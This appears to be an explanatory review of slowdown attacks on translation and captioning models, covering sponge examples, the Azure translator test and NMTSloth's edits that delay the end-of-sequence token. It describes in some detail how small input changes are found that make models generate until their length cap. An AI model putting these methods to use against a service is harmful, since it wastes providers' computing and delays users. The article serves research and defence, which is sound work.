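# Slowdown attacks on machine translation and image captioning: how small input changes make models generate for too long

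## How translation and captioning models decide when to stop

Machine translation systems turn a sentence in one language into another language, and image captioning systems turn a picture into a short description. Modern systems of both kinds are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time, so longer outputs take more time. The output length isn't fixed in advance, and slowdown attacks exploit this. The attacker makes a small change to a sentence or an image that causes the model to keep generating long after a sensible output would have ended, so whoever runs the model waits longer and uses more electricity.

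Security researchers class slowdown attacks as attacks on availability, which make a system's answer late, expensive or impossible to get, rather than attacks on integrity, which make the answer wrong. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) list several other names for these attacks, including sponge attacks and energy-latency attacks. They also distinguish them from ordinary denial of service, where the attacker floods a server with requests. A slowdown attack can work with a single request of normal size, so it often gets past limits on the number or size of a user's requests.

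### The generation loop

A translation model builds its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. The three translators that Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked in *NMTSloth* (2022) have vocabularies of 32,100 to 65,001 tokens. One of these, the end-of-sequence token (EOS), stands for no text, and the output ends when the model selects it. Training sentences end with EOS, so the model learns where an ending is likely. But at every step the model treats EOS like any other token, and no separate component checks whether the translation is finished.

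The translation network has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input once and turns it into an array of numbers, usually written H. The decoder uses H and the tokens generated so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes captioning as working the same way, with an image network as the encoder.

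The translation paper prints the loop as a short piece of Python, which Chen and colleagues took from a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, Robertson's *NLP From Scratch* (2017). Without the library details it comes to this:

```
H = encoder(input)
previous = start token
repeat at most max_length times:
    scores = decoder(previous, state, H)
    next = the token with the highest score
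    if next is EOS: stop
    add next to the output
    previous = next
```

Suppose the right output is "I like reading". The decoder starts from a special start token and gives "I" the highest score. Given "I" as the previous token, it produces "like", and given "like", it produces "reading". On the fourth pass, the end-of-sequence token (EOS) scores highest and the loop ends, so the three-word output takes four decoder calls.

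Each token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one odd choice early on can change everything after it. The loop ends only when the end-of-sequence token (EOS) scores highest at some step or when the counter reaches the length cap, `max_length`. The code doesn't compare the length of the output with the length of the input, or check whether the text has started to repeat.

Engineers cap the output length to prevent endless loops, and they set the cap high enough that it won't cut off a legitimate output. Chen and colleagues chose 60 tokens for captioning because the longest caption in their training data had 53. Caps for translation are usually much higher. Nearly all the public translation models whose settings they collected had caps between 500 and 600 tokens, and the translations of most ordinary sentences are far shorter than that.

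Greedy decoding picks the single highest-scoring token at every step, as the loop above does. It can't go back and change a token that scored well when chosen but led to a poor output. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs, such as the best two. At each step it extends both with possible next tokens, scores the resulting sequences as wholes, and keeps the best two again. At the end it returns the better one. Beam search tends to produce better translations than greedy decoding, but it takes more computation per step. A candidate still finishes only by selecting EOS, and the cap still ends the search if too few candidates finish.

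### What a missed EOS costs

A straight line describes the running time reasonably well:

latency ≈ a + b·n

Here a is the fixed amount of computation the encoder uses, b is the amount each decoder call uses, and n is the output length in tokens, including EOS. Gu and colleagues also treat the computation needed for generation as linear in the number of output steps. An attacker can therefore slow the model by adding steps, without increasing the computation in any single step.

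A hypothetical translator spends a = 40 milliseconds encoding a sentence and b = 20 milliseconds generating each token, with a length cap of 512 tokens. A normal sentence produces 12 tokens, which takes 40 + 12 × 20 = 280 milliseconds. Suppose changing one letter makes EOS rank second instead of first at the twelfth step. If EOS never ranks first after that, the model keeps generating until it reaches the cap. Encoding still takes 40 milliseconds, but the whole translation now takes 40 + 512 × 20 = 10,280 milliseconds, about 37 times as long, for a sentence that looks almost the same.

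For many models, the line somewhat underestimates the time that long outputs take. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current translators, each new token draws on all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, so later steps take longer than early ones. Implementations usually store the intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Even then, Gu and colleagues note, the time per step grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far, and moving data in and out of memory often accounts for most of it. If each earlier token adds 0.02 milliseconds to a step in the invented translator, the 12-token output takes about one millisecond longer and the 512-token output takes 2.6 seconds longer. The captioning models in *NICGSlowDown* have recurrent decoders, which pass a fixed-size summary from step to step, so b should stay about constant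 for them.

### Efficiency robustness and how to measure it

Efficiency robustness is a model's ability to keep the amount of computation it uses steady when its input changes slightly, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have studied accuracy robustness, the ability to maintain output quality under such changes, for much longer.

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) and *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DeepSloth, describe some of the earliest slowdown attacks. These attacks target image classifiers that save energy by skipping layers on easy inputs, and force them to run the layers they would have skipped. Attacks on translation and captioning models instead make the output longer.

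The classifier experiments also show that a network's robustness to accuracy attacks can differ from its robustness to slowdown attacks. Hong and colleagues ran standard accuracy attacks on networks that can stop at an early layer once they are confident. One attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 89% to 10% but made it faster. Its early-exit efficacy, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the network stops sooner, rose from 0.77 to 0.85. Testing a model against accuracy attacks may therefore not show whether an attacker can slow it down.

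A slowdown attack can damage the output as well as lengthen it. On one captioning model, Chen and colleagues saw the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written reference captions, fall from 0.17 to 0.00 under attack. *AESOP* (2026), a paper on pipelines of several models, describes efficiency attacks as preserving correct outputs. That can be true of a classifier, whose answer is a single label, but it may not hold for a caption that runs on for dozens of extra words.

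Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of efficiency attacks, keep attacks on the computation within one pass apart from attacks on the number of passes. Their general formula covers both. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise C(N, H, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where N is the model, H the hardware (not the encoder's output, as above), x the seed input and C the cost in time, energy or arithmetic operations. The perturbation size ε limits how much the attacker may change, and the altered input must also remain a valid one. For translation and captioning the attackers put the number of decoder calls in place of C, since that number does not depend on the machine.

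Three percentages then express the result. With x for the seed input and x′ for the attacked one, the increase in decoder calls is

I-Loops = (Loops(x′) / Loops(x) − 1) × 100%

where Loops(x) is the number of decoder calls that input x needs. I-Latency and I-Energy apply the same formula to running time and energy use. The captioning work writes I-Loops as I-Loop and omits the energy measure. All three measures are percentage increases, so 100% means a doubling and 0% means no change. The length cap limits how high I-Loops can go, which matters when comparing tasks with different caps.

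The invented translator shows how far the percentages can drift apart even though the same 500 extra tokens cause all of them:

| Quantity | Seed input | Attacked input | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder calls | 12 | 512 | 4,167% |
| Latency, a = 40 ms | 280 ms | 10,280 ms | 3,571% |
| Latency, a = 400 ms | 640 ms | 10,640 ms | 1,563% |
| Latency, a = 40 ms, later steps dearer | 281 ms | 12,896 ms | 4,484% |

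Under the straight-line model, I-Latency equals I-Loops multiplied by b·n / (a + b·n), where n is the seed's output length. That fraction is the share of the original running time spent on decoding. Latency therefore can never rise by a larger percentage than the number of decoder calls, and a slower encoder makes the rise in latency smaller for the same rise in calls.

Real measurements only partly fit this linear model. On a captioning model with a large image encoder, Chen and colleagues raised decoder calls by 484% but latency by only 199% on a CPU and 290% on a GPU, as expected if a substantial share of the running time is fixed. For another of their models, though, the implied decoding share of CPU time is 18% under one version of the attack and 3% under another, when it should be the same. Either the timings are noisy or the model leaves something out. Some translation results also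 exceed the model's limit, which is that latency cannot rise by a larger percentage than decoder calls. Chen and colleagues report that replacing one token in the input of the Helsinki-NLP translator raised decoder calls by 2,698% on average and CPU latency by 3,154%, though GPU latency rose by only 1,954%. Later decoding steps may take longer, which would explain the CPU figure, but the experiment did not time individual steps. Decoder calls are a steadier measure of an attack's effect on the model than latency and energy, which also depend on the machine.

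### What the attacker knows and may change

Attacks also differ in how much access they need. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For slowdown attacks, access to the model's parameters matters most because it lets the attacker compute gradients. For each number that represents the input, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would make EOS less likely, and how strongly. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send inputs and observe the responses. That can still be enough for an attack. Gu and colleagues describe black-box attackers who prepare inputs on a substitute model and hope they also work on the target, and others who use response time as feedback. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when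 the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

*NMTSloth* and *NICGSlowDown* both rely on the model's gradients, so they need white-box access. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as requiring only black-box access, but that is true of only some of them. White-box results are useful to people testing their own models because they show how badly a model can behave when the attacker has full access to it. They are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial service.

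Perturbation size, ε, is measured differently for text and for images. For text, it is the number of edits, and Chen and colleagues allow one to three altered tokens per sentence. This number doesn't reflect how much an edit changes the meaning, so even a single edit can be obvious to readers, as in their example "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?" (ε = 1).

An image is a long list of brightness values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each value can move by a tiny amount. Researchers mostly use two distances for this:

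L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 measures the total change across the whole image, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. L-infinity limits the change to each value, regardless of how many values change. In the captioning work, Chen and colleagues set the limits at 40 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity. The L-infinity limit is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting every one by 0.03 gives an L2 distance of about 11.6, so the L2 limit of 40 allows far more total change. The attack's L2 perturbations averaged only 4.64.

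## Sponge examples: the first attacks on translation speed and a test on Microsoft's translator

The first attacks on the speed of translation models came from a group at Cambridge and Toronto. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for short inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible, and named them after the way a sponge soaks up water. Their first preprint, from June 2020, covered only models they ran on their own hardware. A revision in May 2021 added a test on Microsoft's commercial translator, in which the response time reportedly rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, though the 1-millisecond figure is harder to believe.

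### The energy gap

Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between a network's average and worst-case energy use the energy gap. They look for it among inputs of the same size, meaning texts with the same number of characters or images with the same number of pixels, because anyone can slow a translator down by sending it a longer text.

A network's energy use depends mostly on how many arithmetic operations it performs and how often it reads or writes memory. The researchers had two hypotheses, which they called computation dimensions and data sparsity, about why these numbers might vary between inputs of equal size.

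Computation dimensions are the sizes of the arrays that the model works on. For a transformer translator, they put the cost of the generation loop at the order of

t_in × e_in × t_out × e_out

where t_in and t_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and e_in and e_out are the embedding sizes, the lengths of the lists of numbers that represent each token. Because the formula multiplies the token counts, an attacker gains twice by raising both. If the input tokens quadruple and the output grows in proportion, the cost can grow up to sixteenfold. Shumailov and colleagues also list the embedding sizes among the things an attacker could manipulate, but engineers normally fix those when they build the model. That leaves the two token counts.

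The number of characters doesn't determine the number of input tokens. A translator splits text using a dictionary of common word pieces, so a familiar word needs few tokens and an unfamiliar string needs many. The paper's example is the word for a fear of being forgotten:

| 16-character input | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | ath, az, agor, aphobia | 4 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | ath, az, agor, aph, p, bi, a | 7 |
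| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | every character separately | 16 |

A single typing error nearly doubles the count, and slashes between the letters bring it to the maximum.

Data sparsity is the share of zeros among the numbers inside the network. Many networks apply ReLU, max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves fewer zeros makes such a chip do more work. Reducing sparsity is the only one of the two methods available against a model that resizes every image to the same dimensions and returns a single label.

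### The genetic search

Gradients are awkward to use on text, because nobody can change a token by a tiny amount. Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead, which needs only a cost for each candidate input:

1. Fill a pool with random texts of the same size.
2. Run each text through the model and record its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive 10% as parents.
4. Join the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and sometimes swap the two parts.
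5. Change some of the words at random.
6. Measure the new pool and repeat.

The joining step can, for instance, combine "availability" and "exploitation" into "availtation", which a random change can turn into "availnation". The researchers noticed that backslashes soon spread through the pool, splitting words into single characters much as the slashes do in the table. Joining two parents sometimes put two ordinary letters side by side where the halves met, which wasted a couple of characters. Swapping the halves helped slightly.

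For images they also tried a gradient-based method. It uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to find the image that maximises

Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations, the numbers that layer l produces. Larger activations throughout the network leave fewer zeros for the chip to skip.

The sponge examples paper considers three attackers. The white-box attacker ranks inputs by an estimate of the operations each one needs. The interactive black-box attacker can send unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes. The blind attacker can't measure anything on the target and has to reuse sponge examples made for another model. For translation, even the white-box attacker uses the genetic search instead of gradients, so knowing the model's parameters only gives it a less noisy score for ranking inputs.

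That advantage was modest in a trial on an English-to-French translator. Searches guided by measured time, measured energy or estimated operations each raised all three measures. Time was the noisiest guide because it varied with the state of the hardware.

### Results on the researchers' own machines

The main white-box experiment attacked four transformer translators built for WMT, an annual translation competition. Each search kept a pool of 1,000 texts for 1,000 rounds, although most searches levelled off within 100. The inputs had size 15, apparently in characters. The researchers measured time and energy on a graphics processor (GPU), and used a simulator they wrote to estimate energy on a specialised chip (ASIC). The factors below compare sponge examples, or random strings in the last column, with natural text.

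| Translator | GPU energy | ASIC energy | GPU time | GPU energy, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 2014 | 4.32× | 4.74× | 3.89× | 2.72× |
| English–German, 2016 | 27.84× | 30.83× | 24.18× | 1.55× |
| English–German, 2018 | 30.81× | 30.55× | 26.49× | 1.36× |
| English–Russian, 2019 | 26.43× | 25.26× | 22.85× | 2.76× |

Energy use rose only 11% to 16% more than running time did. Energy is power multiplied by time, so most of the increase came from the GPU running for longer, and only a little from it drawing more power. The load still pushed the GPU past the temperature at which it slows itself down several times, and sometimes crashed the driver software.

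Two language-understanding tasks give a rough idea of how much input tokens contribute on their own, because neither needs a generation loop. In CoLA a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another. With inputs of size 50, sponge examples raised GPU energy by a factor of only 2.06 on CoLA and 2.16 on MNLI, so the much larger factors for German and Russian probably came mainly from longer outputs. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of input and output, because on WSC, a task about what a pronoun refers to, the factor was 26.64 with the same underlying model, RoBERTa.

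The simulated energy figures also suggest that the German and Russian outputs reached a length cap. Sponge examples for those three translators used between 47,900 and 49,600 millijoules each, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06. For French, the average was about 8,500 and the standard deviation 166. Three different models would be unlikely to use such similar amounts of energy unless something stopped them at about the same point. A pool of near-identical texts could also explain the tiny spread within each model, but not the similar totals. This is an inference, because Shumailov and colleagues report energy and time rather than output lengths. If it is right, the cap did more than the search to determine the factor of about 30, and the French search never found an input that kept the model generating until it reached the cap.

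The blind attacker did much worse. The researchers took sponge examples that they had found on the 2016 German translator and sent them to the other three:

| Target | GPU energy | GPU time | CPU energy | CPU time | ASIC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 2014 | 2.81× | 3.27× | 2.18× | 1.95× | 2.52× |
| English–German, 2018 | 1.75× | 1.64× | 2.54× | 2.38× | 1.93× |
| English–Russian, 2019 | 2.68× | 3.03× | 2.04× | 2.01× | 2.34× |
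| Original model | 40.94× | 42.98× | 33.61× | 26.20× | 35.62× |

Shumailov and colleagues present this as evidence that sponge examples transfer between models and hardware. The evidence for transfer between kinds of hardware is convincing, since the same inputs slowed the original model on every platform. The evidence for transfer between models is much weaker. In the main experiment, random strings raised GPU energy by factors of 2.72, 1.36 and 2.76 on the same three targets, compared with 2.81, 1.75 and 2.68 for the transferred sponge examples. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different baselines, but it gives little sign that a blind attacker gains much by searching for sponge examples instead of using random strings.

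The exact factors should be read with some caution. The 2016 German translator's GPU energy rose 27.84-fold in one experiment and 40.94-fold in the other, and the researchers warn that energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similarly configured servers. The headline numbers also changed between versions of the paper. In the first preprint, Shumailov and colleagues reported increases of up to 200 times in energy and 70 times in latency, and *How to jam neural networks*, a post on the Cambridge group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, described slowing language systems down "over 100 times". The 70-fold slowdown came from WSC with inputs of size 100, a setting the revised table leaves out. The translation results changed less, as the first preprint already reported an increase of about 30 times in simulated energy for English to German.

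### Much weaker effects on image classifiers

Sponge examples raised the simulated energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3% over natural photographs. These networks run the same operations on every image, so the attacker can only reduce the number of zeros among the computed values, and natural photographs already produce few zeros. In ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, about 87% of the values were non-zero for natural images, and the theoretical maximum was 98%. The gradient method usually did better than the genetic search, which gained about 0.1% on ResNet-18 and ended slightly below natural images on MobileNet, a network designed for phones.

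Effects this small were lost in measurement noise on a GPU. On a CPU, the researchers needed 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to establish a difference of 1.5% for MobileNet. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) re-examined both image attacks and derived simpler ones that work about as well and take a fraction of the computing time. We can conclude little about captioning from these results, because captioning models also generate text, and an attack can make them generate for longer.

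### The test on Microsoft's translator

For the commercial test, Shumailov and colleagues ran the interactive black-box search on Microsoft's Azure translator. They knew nothing about its architecture or training data, and ranked inputs only by response time. Every input had 50 characters. They ran four searches back to back, each with a pool of 500 texts and 50 rounds, for a total of 100,000 requests. They sent these one at a time from a server on the same continent as Azure's. Including other tests, they paid for about 200,000 requests, which they sent at night.

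All four searches found inputs that took Azure far longer to translate than natural text. The slowest took about 6 seconds, compared with a reported average of 1 millisecond for natural text, which is a 6,000-fold slowdown. Some of the 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, and Azure returned confidence scores above 0.9 for the translations.

Network delay can't explain the result, because the latency that Azure reported rose along with the delay the researchers measured at their own server. Azure may instead have been throttling their account, deliberately slowing its responses after so many requests. Shumailov and colleagues cite the consistency of the four runs as evidence against this. The long translations seem like better evidence, since throttling wouldn't lengthen them.

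Azure's response times rose and fell from round to round, which hadn't happened on the researchers' own machines. They suspect that Azure cached earlier translations and returned them almost instantly when the same text was sent again. Caching would have worked against the attack, because a good sponge example would be slow only once. It would also have made it difficult to confirm a 6-second response by resending the text. Since the reported figure is a maximum over many requests, an unrelated delay on one of them could have inflated it.

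The 1-millisecond baseline is the weakest part. Martin (2020), in *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services*, asked about the translator's time limits on Microsoft's support forum and was told that a short request typically takes 150 to 300 milliseconds and that the maximum response time is 13 seconds. Microsoft's *service limits* page now gives the same typical range for texts of up to 100 characters, and a maximum of 15 seconds. Compared with that range, 6 seconds is a slowdown of 20 to 40 times, similar to what the researchers measured on their own GPU for German and Russian.

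A response time of 1 millisecond is also physically doubtful, at least if it was measured from the researchers' server. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a data centre more than 100 kilometres away couldn't have answered that fast even if translation took no time. Cached answers might explain a very low processing time on Azure's side. A mix-up of units is also possible, since the paper's main results table labels GPU times as milliseconds while the transfer table gives very similar values in seconds. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that Azure's energy use rose by a factor in the thousands, but they couldn't measure it, and the estimate depends on the same baseline. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on spiking neural networks, still repeats the rise from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

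Even a 20-fold slowdown would matter to a provider. Microsoft charges by the character, not by computing time, so an attacker pays no more for a slow 50-character request than for a quick one. The researchers used only 50 of the 10,000 characters that Azure then accepted per request, and expected longer inputs to have a larger effect. They informed Microsoft and worked with it to add sponge examples to MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, where they now appear under *Resource-Intensive Queries*. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation. As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues propose stopping any request that uses more computing resources than a limit derived from natural inputs.

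### Inputs without a seed sentence

The genetic search starts from random text, with no seed input to stay close to, so it has no perturbation size ε. It selects text only for how much time or energy the model uses to process it, so the result can be a meaningless string of letters and slashes. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes sponge examples as preserving the model's predicted class, but neither the genetic search nor the gradient method requires this.

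An attacker who only wants to waste a provider's computing time can send any text, so their sponge examples don't need to look natural. But unnatural text is a problem for someone who wants to slow the translation of another person's message without the change being obvious. It also limits what engineers can learn from the experiments about accidental slowdowns. The misspelt "Athazagoraphobia" shows that a typing error can add input tokens, but it doesn't show that one error in an otherwise normal sentence can keep a translator from stopping.

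Because sponge examples have no seed sentence, their slowdown is also measured differently. I-Latency compares an attacked sentence with its own original, whereas Shumailov and colleagues compare sponge examples with the average for natural text. Their 26.49-fold slowdown of the 2018 German translator equals an increase of 2,549%, but it doesn't measure how much a small edit can slow down the translation of a given sentence.

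## NMTSloth: one changed character or word in a translated sentence

NMTSloth takes an ordinary sentence and searches for a small edit that makes the translation model generate for too long. In the paper's motivating example, Chen and colleagues sent a German sentence to a public German-to-English translator on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the translation took 0.876 seconds. After they inserted the letter "b" into one word, the translation took 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long.

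The paper prints the word as "Genäckstück", which isn't a German word and is probably a slip for "Gepäckstück", a piece of luggage. If the slip was in the sentence itself, the input already had one typo before the researchers added another. They don't give the output lengths, but judging by the times, the second translation probably ran to the model's 512-token cap. Generating 512 tokens in 20.4 seconds takes about 40 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the 0.876-second translation would have about 22 tokens, a normal length for a sentence.

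NMTSloth grew out of TranSlowDown, an attack that Chen and most of the same colleagues described in 2021. TranSlowDown also delayed the end-of-sequence token (EOS), and inserting three characters could make a translation take more than ten times as long on a CPU.

Chen and colleagues present NMTSloth as the first framework for testing the efficiency of machine translation systems, although Shumailov and colleagues had attacked such systems two years earlier without using seed sentences.

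### How public translators limit their output

In the Hugging Face software, two settings can end a translation when EOS doesn't: `max_length`, the length cap, and `max_time`, a limit on running time. Chen and colleagues checked for both settings in the 1,455 translation models on the Hugging Face site and found configuration files for 1,438 of them. Of these files, 1,400 included a length cap and none included a time limit. They attribute the missing time limits to differences in hardware, because a sensible limit for a fast machine would cut off good translations on a slow one.

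The 1,400 caps ranged from 20 to 1,024 tokens, and 1,370 of them (97.86%) were between 500 and 600. Nine were above 1,000 and 21 were below 400. Chen and colleagues reject much lower caps as a defence because these would cut off long translations, and propose an input detector instead.

The near-uniformity may not reflect what engineers in general consider a safe cap. Eight of the ten most downloaded models came from one group, Helsinki-NLP, and all eight had a cap of 512. If that group also supplied most of the other models, the 97.86% largely reflects a default that it set once and copied. Anyone who downloads one of these models and keeps its default settings is exposed either way, because the model can write several hundred tokens for a ten-word sentence.

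### The quantity that the search tries to lower

An attacker wants as many decoder calls as possible, but that number is a poor guide for a gradient search. It changes in whole steps, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves it exactly where it was. NMTSloth therefore works with a smoother quantity that it tries to make small:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ)), summed over steps i = 1 to n

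Here n is the number of steps in the current translation of x, oᵢ is the token the model chose at step i, and pᵢ gives the model's probabilities at that step. The first term is the probability of stopping, and the second is the probability of oᵢ.

The second term may help an attacker lengthen the output. *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an extension of the same work, explains that a model tends to predict EOS once its output forms a complete sentence. Making the model less sure of each chosen token pushes it off its original sentence, and the new one may take longer to reach a natural end.

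Take the translation "I like reading" again, with invented probabilities:

| Step | Chosen token | Its probability | Probability of EOS | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | like | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 3 | reading | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 4 | EOS | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The sums add up to 4.20, so f = 4.20 / 4 = 1.05. Chen and colleagues call f a probability, but it can go as high as 2. The final step counts EOS twice, because EOS is also the chosen token at that step.

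The example also shows that f is only loosely related to output length. The chosen tokens contribute 3.25 of the 4.20, so an edit could lower f a good deal by splitting the model's probability more evenly between "I" and "We" at the first step, and the translation might still end after four tokens. Because f only covers the steps of the current translation, an edit that delays EOS by one step can have the same f as one that prevents it until the cap. The search distinguishes such edits at the end by running the model on the edited sentences.

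### Choosing which word to edit

For each number in an input token's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which f changes with that number. NMTSloth adds these rates up for each token:

gᵢ = Σ ∂f/∂tkᵢʲ, summed over the dimensions j of the embedding

where tkᵢʲ is the jth number in the embedding of the ith input token. The tokens with the greatest influence on f are the "critical" ones, and NMTSloth edits one of them in each round.

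Adding the rates with their signs is slightly odd, because a token with rates of +0.5 and −0.5 gets a score of 0 even though changing it could move f a lot. Summing absolute values or squares would avoid this. With the score as printed, the attack may sometimes miss the best word to edit, in which case the reported slowdowns would underestimate what an attacker with full access could do.

### Three kinds of edit

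The paper's diagram of the method uses a sentence that begins "If you understand this one", in which "understand" is the critical word. A character edit changes it to "undaerstand", a token edit replaces it with "share", and a structure edit replaces it with "know".

Character edits insert one letter or digit anywhere in the word. A word of l characters has l + 1 places for the insertion, so with a set C of possible characters there are

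(l + 1) × |C|

candidates. With upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits, C has 26 + 26 + 10 = 62 members, and a 10-letter word has 11 × 62 = 682 candidates. Ten of these are duplicates, because inserting an "a" just before an existing "a" gives the same string as inserting it just after, so 672 are distinct. The set that Chen and colleagues actually used may have been larger. Their own example of a character edit, "Miya-zawa", contains a hyphen, which is neither a letter nor a digit.

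The gradient can't rank these candidates directly, because a misspelt word such as "undaerstand" splits into several tokens and has no single embedding. NMTSloth instead lists all the insertions and chooses among them in the final step.

Structure edits are meant to keep the sentence grammatical. NMTSloth parses the sentence into a constituency tree, which shows how its words group into phrases, and uses BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words, to find a replacement that leaves the tree unchanged. In "Our group is detecting bugs", "team" can replace "group". The edits can still change the meaning, as when two of them turn "Do you know who Rie Miyazawa is?" into "Do you remember what Rie Miyazawa is?"

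Token edits have no such restriction. The paper defines the problem as replacing tokens with others of equivalent meaning, but the search considers the whole vocabulary, and one of its suggestions for the sentence above is "If you old this one". A reader would notice that at once, but an automatic filter that only checks the length of a request would miss it.

### A sign that points the wrong way

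To choose the replacement token, NMTSloth uses the gradient to estimate what each possible swap would do. Writing E(w) for the embedding of token w, the estimate for replacing a source token with a target token is

I(source, target) = Σ (Eʲ(target) − Eʲ(source)) × ∂f/∂tkʲ, summed over j

Each term multiplies how far one number in the embedding moves by how fast f changes with that number, so the sum is a linear estimate of the change in f. Chen and colleagues then select the target with the largest I.

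But f is the quantity that the attack wants to reduce, and the largest I belongs to the token with the largest predicted rise. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, the source token is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.05, −0.02):

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in f |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07 |
| B | (2, 0) | +0.05 + 0.02 = +0.07 |

Candidate A should make the model less inclined to stop, yet the printed rule selects B.

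This kind of search usually has the opposite sign. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer, whatever text they are added to. They chose the token with the smallest value of the same product because they wanted to lower a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to that answer. Feng and colleagues reprinted Chen's formula in 2024 without changing the sign.

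The simplest explanation is that the paper is missing a minus sign and the code is correct. The results can't confirm this, because NMTSloth tests its candidates on the model before choosing one, which could partly make up for a bad ranking. Even a correct ranking would be rough, because it relies on a straight-line estimate that is reliable for small movements, and swapping one word for another is a large one.

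### Running every candidate

In the final step, NMTSloth translates every candidate sentence and keeps the one with the longest output. For a perturbation size of ε = 2 or 3, it repeats the procedure on the edited sentence, starting with the search for a critical token.

This step explains how the attack can succeed with such an indirect objective. The gradient only has to find a word where some edit delays EOS, and running the model then shows which edit does. When editing characters, the search can try several hundred edits at each chosen word.

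### The experiment and its confusing labels

Chen and colleagues tested three translators, using 1,000 randomly chosen seed inputs for each. H-NLP, from Helsinki-NLP, had a length cap of 512 tokens. AllenAI's translator and Google's T5 had caps of 200. However, the survey of public settings lists a cap of 300 for the small version of T5, which is the version the researchers cite. The researchers measured time and energy on an Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia 1080 Ti GPU.

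The paper is inconsistent about the languages. The text says H-NLP translates English into Chinese and T5 translates English into German, but the table of models swaps the two. H-NLP very likely translates into German, because the reference list links to a model named `opus-mt-en-de`, where "de" stands for German. Feng and colleagues link to the same model and also label it English to Chinese. For T5, the text's description of a model fine-tuned on English to German seems more likely to be right than the table, so all three translators probably produced German. The paper is also inconsistent about the AllenAI model's date. Chen and colleagues call it WMT14, describe it as trained for the 2019 competition and link to a model with "wmt16" in its name.

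This matters to anyone repeating the experiment or explaining the differences between models, because normal output length varies by language. It does not affect whether an edit can lengthen a translation.

For comparison, the researchers ran four existing methods that test whether translations are correct:

- SIT changes a word and checks whether the grammatical structure of the translation stays the same.
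- TransRepair changes a word and checks whether the rest of the translation stays the same.
- Seq2Sick replaces tokens to produce a completely different translation.
- SynError adds typing errors, such as swapped letters and slips to a neighbouring key.

### How much longer the translations became

The table gives the average I-Loops, the percentage increase in decoder calls. The last column gives the highest score among the four comparison methods.

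| Translator | ε | Character edits | Token edits | Structure edits | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | 1 | 564% | 2,698% | 142% | 19% |
| H-NLP | 3 | 1,358% | 3,918% | 612% | 20% |
| AllenAI | 1 | 35% | 25% | 66% | 7% |
| AllenAI | 3 | 103% | 57% | 129% | 7% |
| T5 | 1 | 169% | 307% | 78% | 7% |
| T5 | 3 | 205% | 329% | 83% | 8% |

One token edit multiplied H-NLP's decoder calls by 28 on average, and three multiplied them by 40. After one token edit, T5 needed about four times as many calls, and AllenAI's translator needed only a quarter more. H-NLP's scores are hard to compare with the other two because its cap was different. But AllenAI and T5 had the same cap, so the cap alone can't explain why token edits slowed AllenAI so much less. The most effective kind of edit also varied between models. On AllenAI, grammatical structure edits worked better than the other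 two kinds.

T5's score for token edits is 328.94% at both ε = 2 and ε = 3. Two averages over 1,000 sentences are unlikely to match to two decimal places by chance. Most likely, every translation had already reached the cap after two edits, so a third could not make any of them longer.

Latency measurements were noisier than the decoder-call counts. On H-NLP, SIT's edits raised decoder calls by 12% while CPU latency fell by 2%. On AllenAI, NMTSloth's token edits raised decoder calls by 25% and CPU latency by 49%, while its character edits raised calls by 35% and latency by 27%. Latency differences of ten or twenty percentage points therefore mean little here, but noise of that size could not explain NMTSloth's H-NLP results.

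### The range in the abstract

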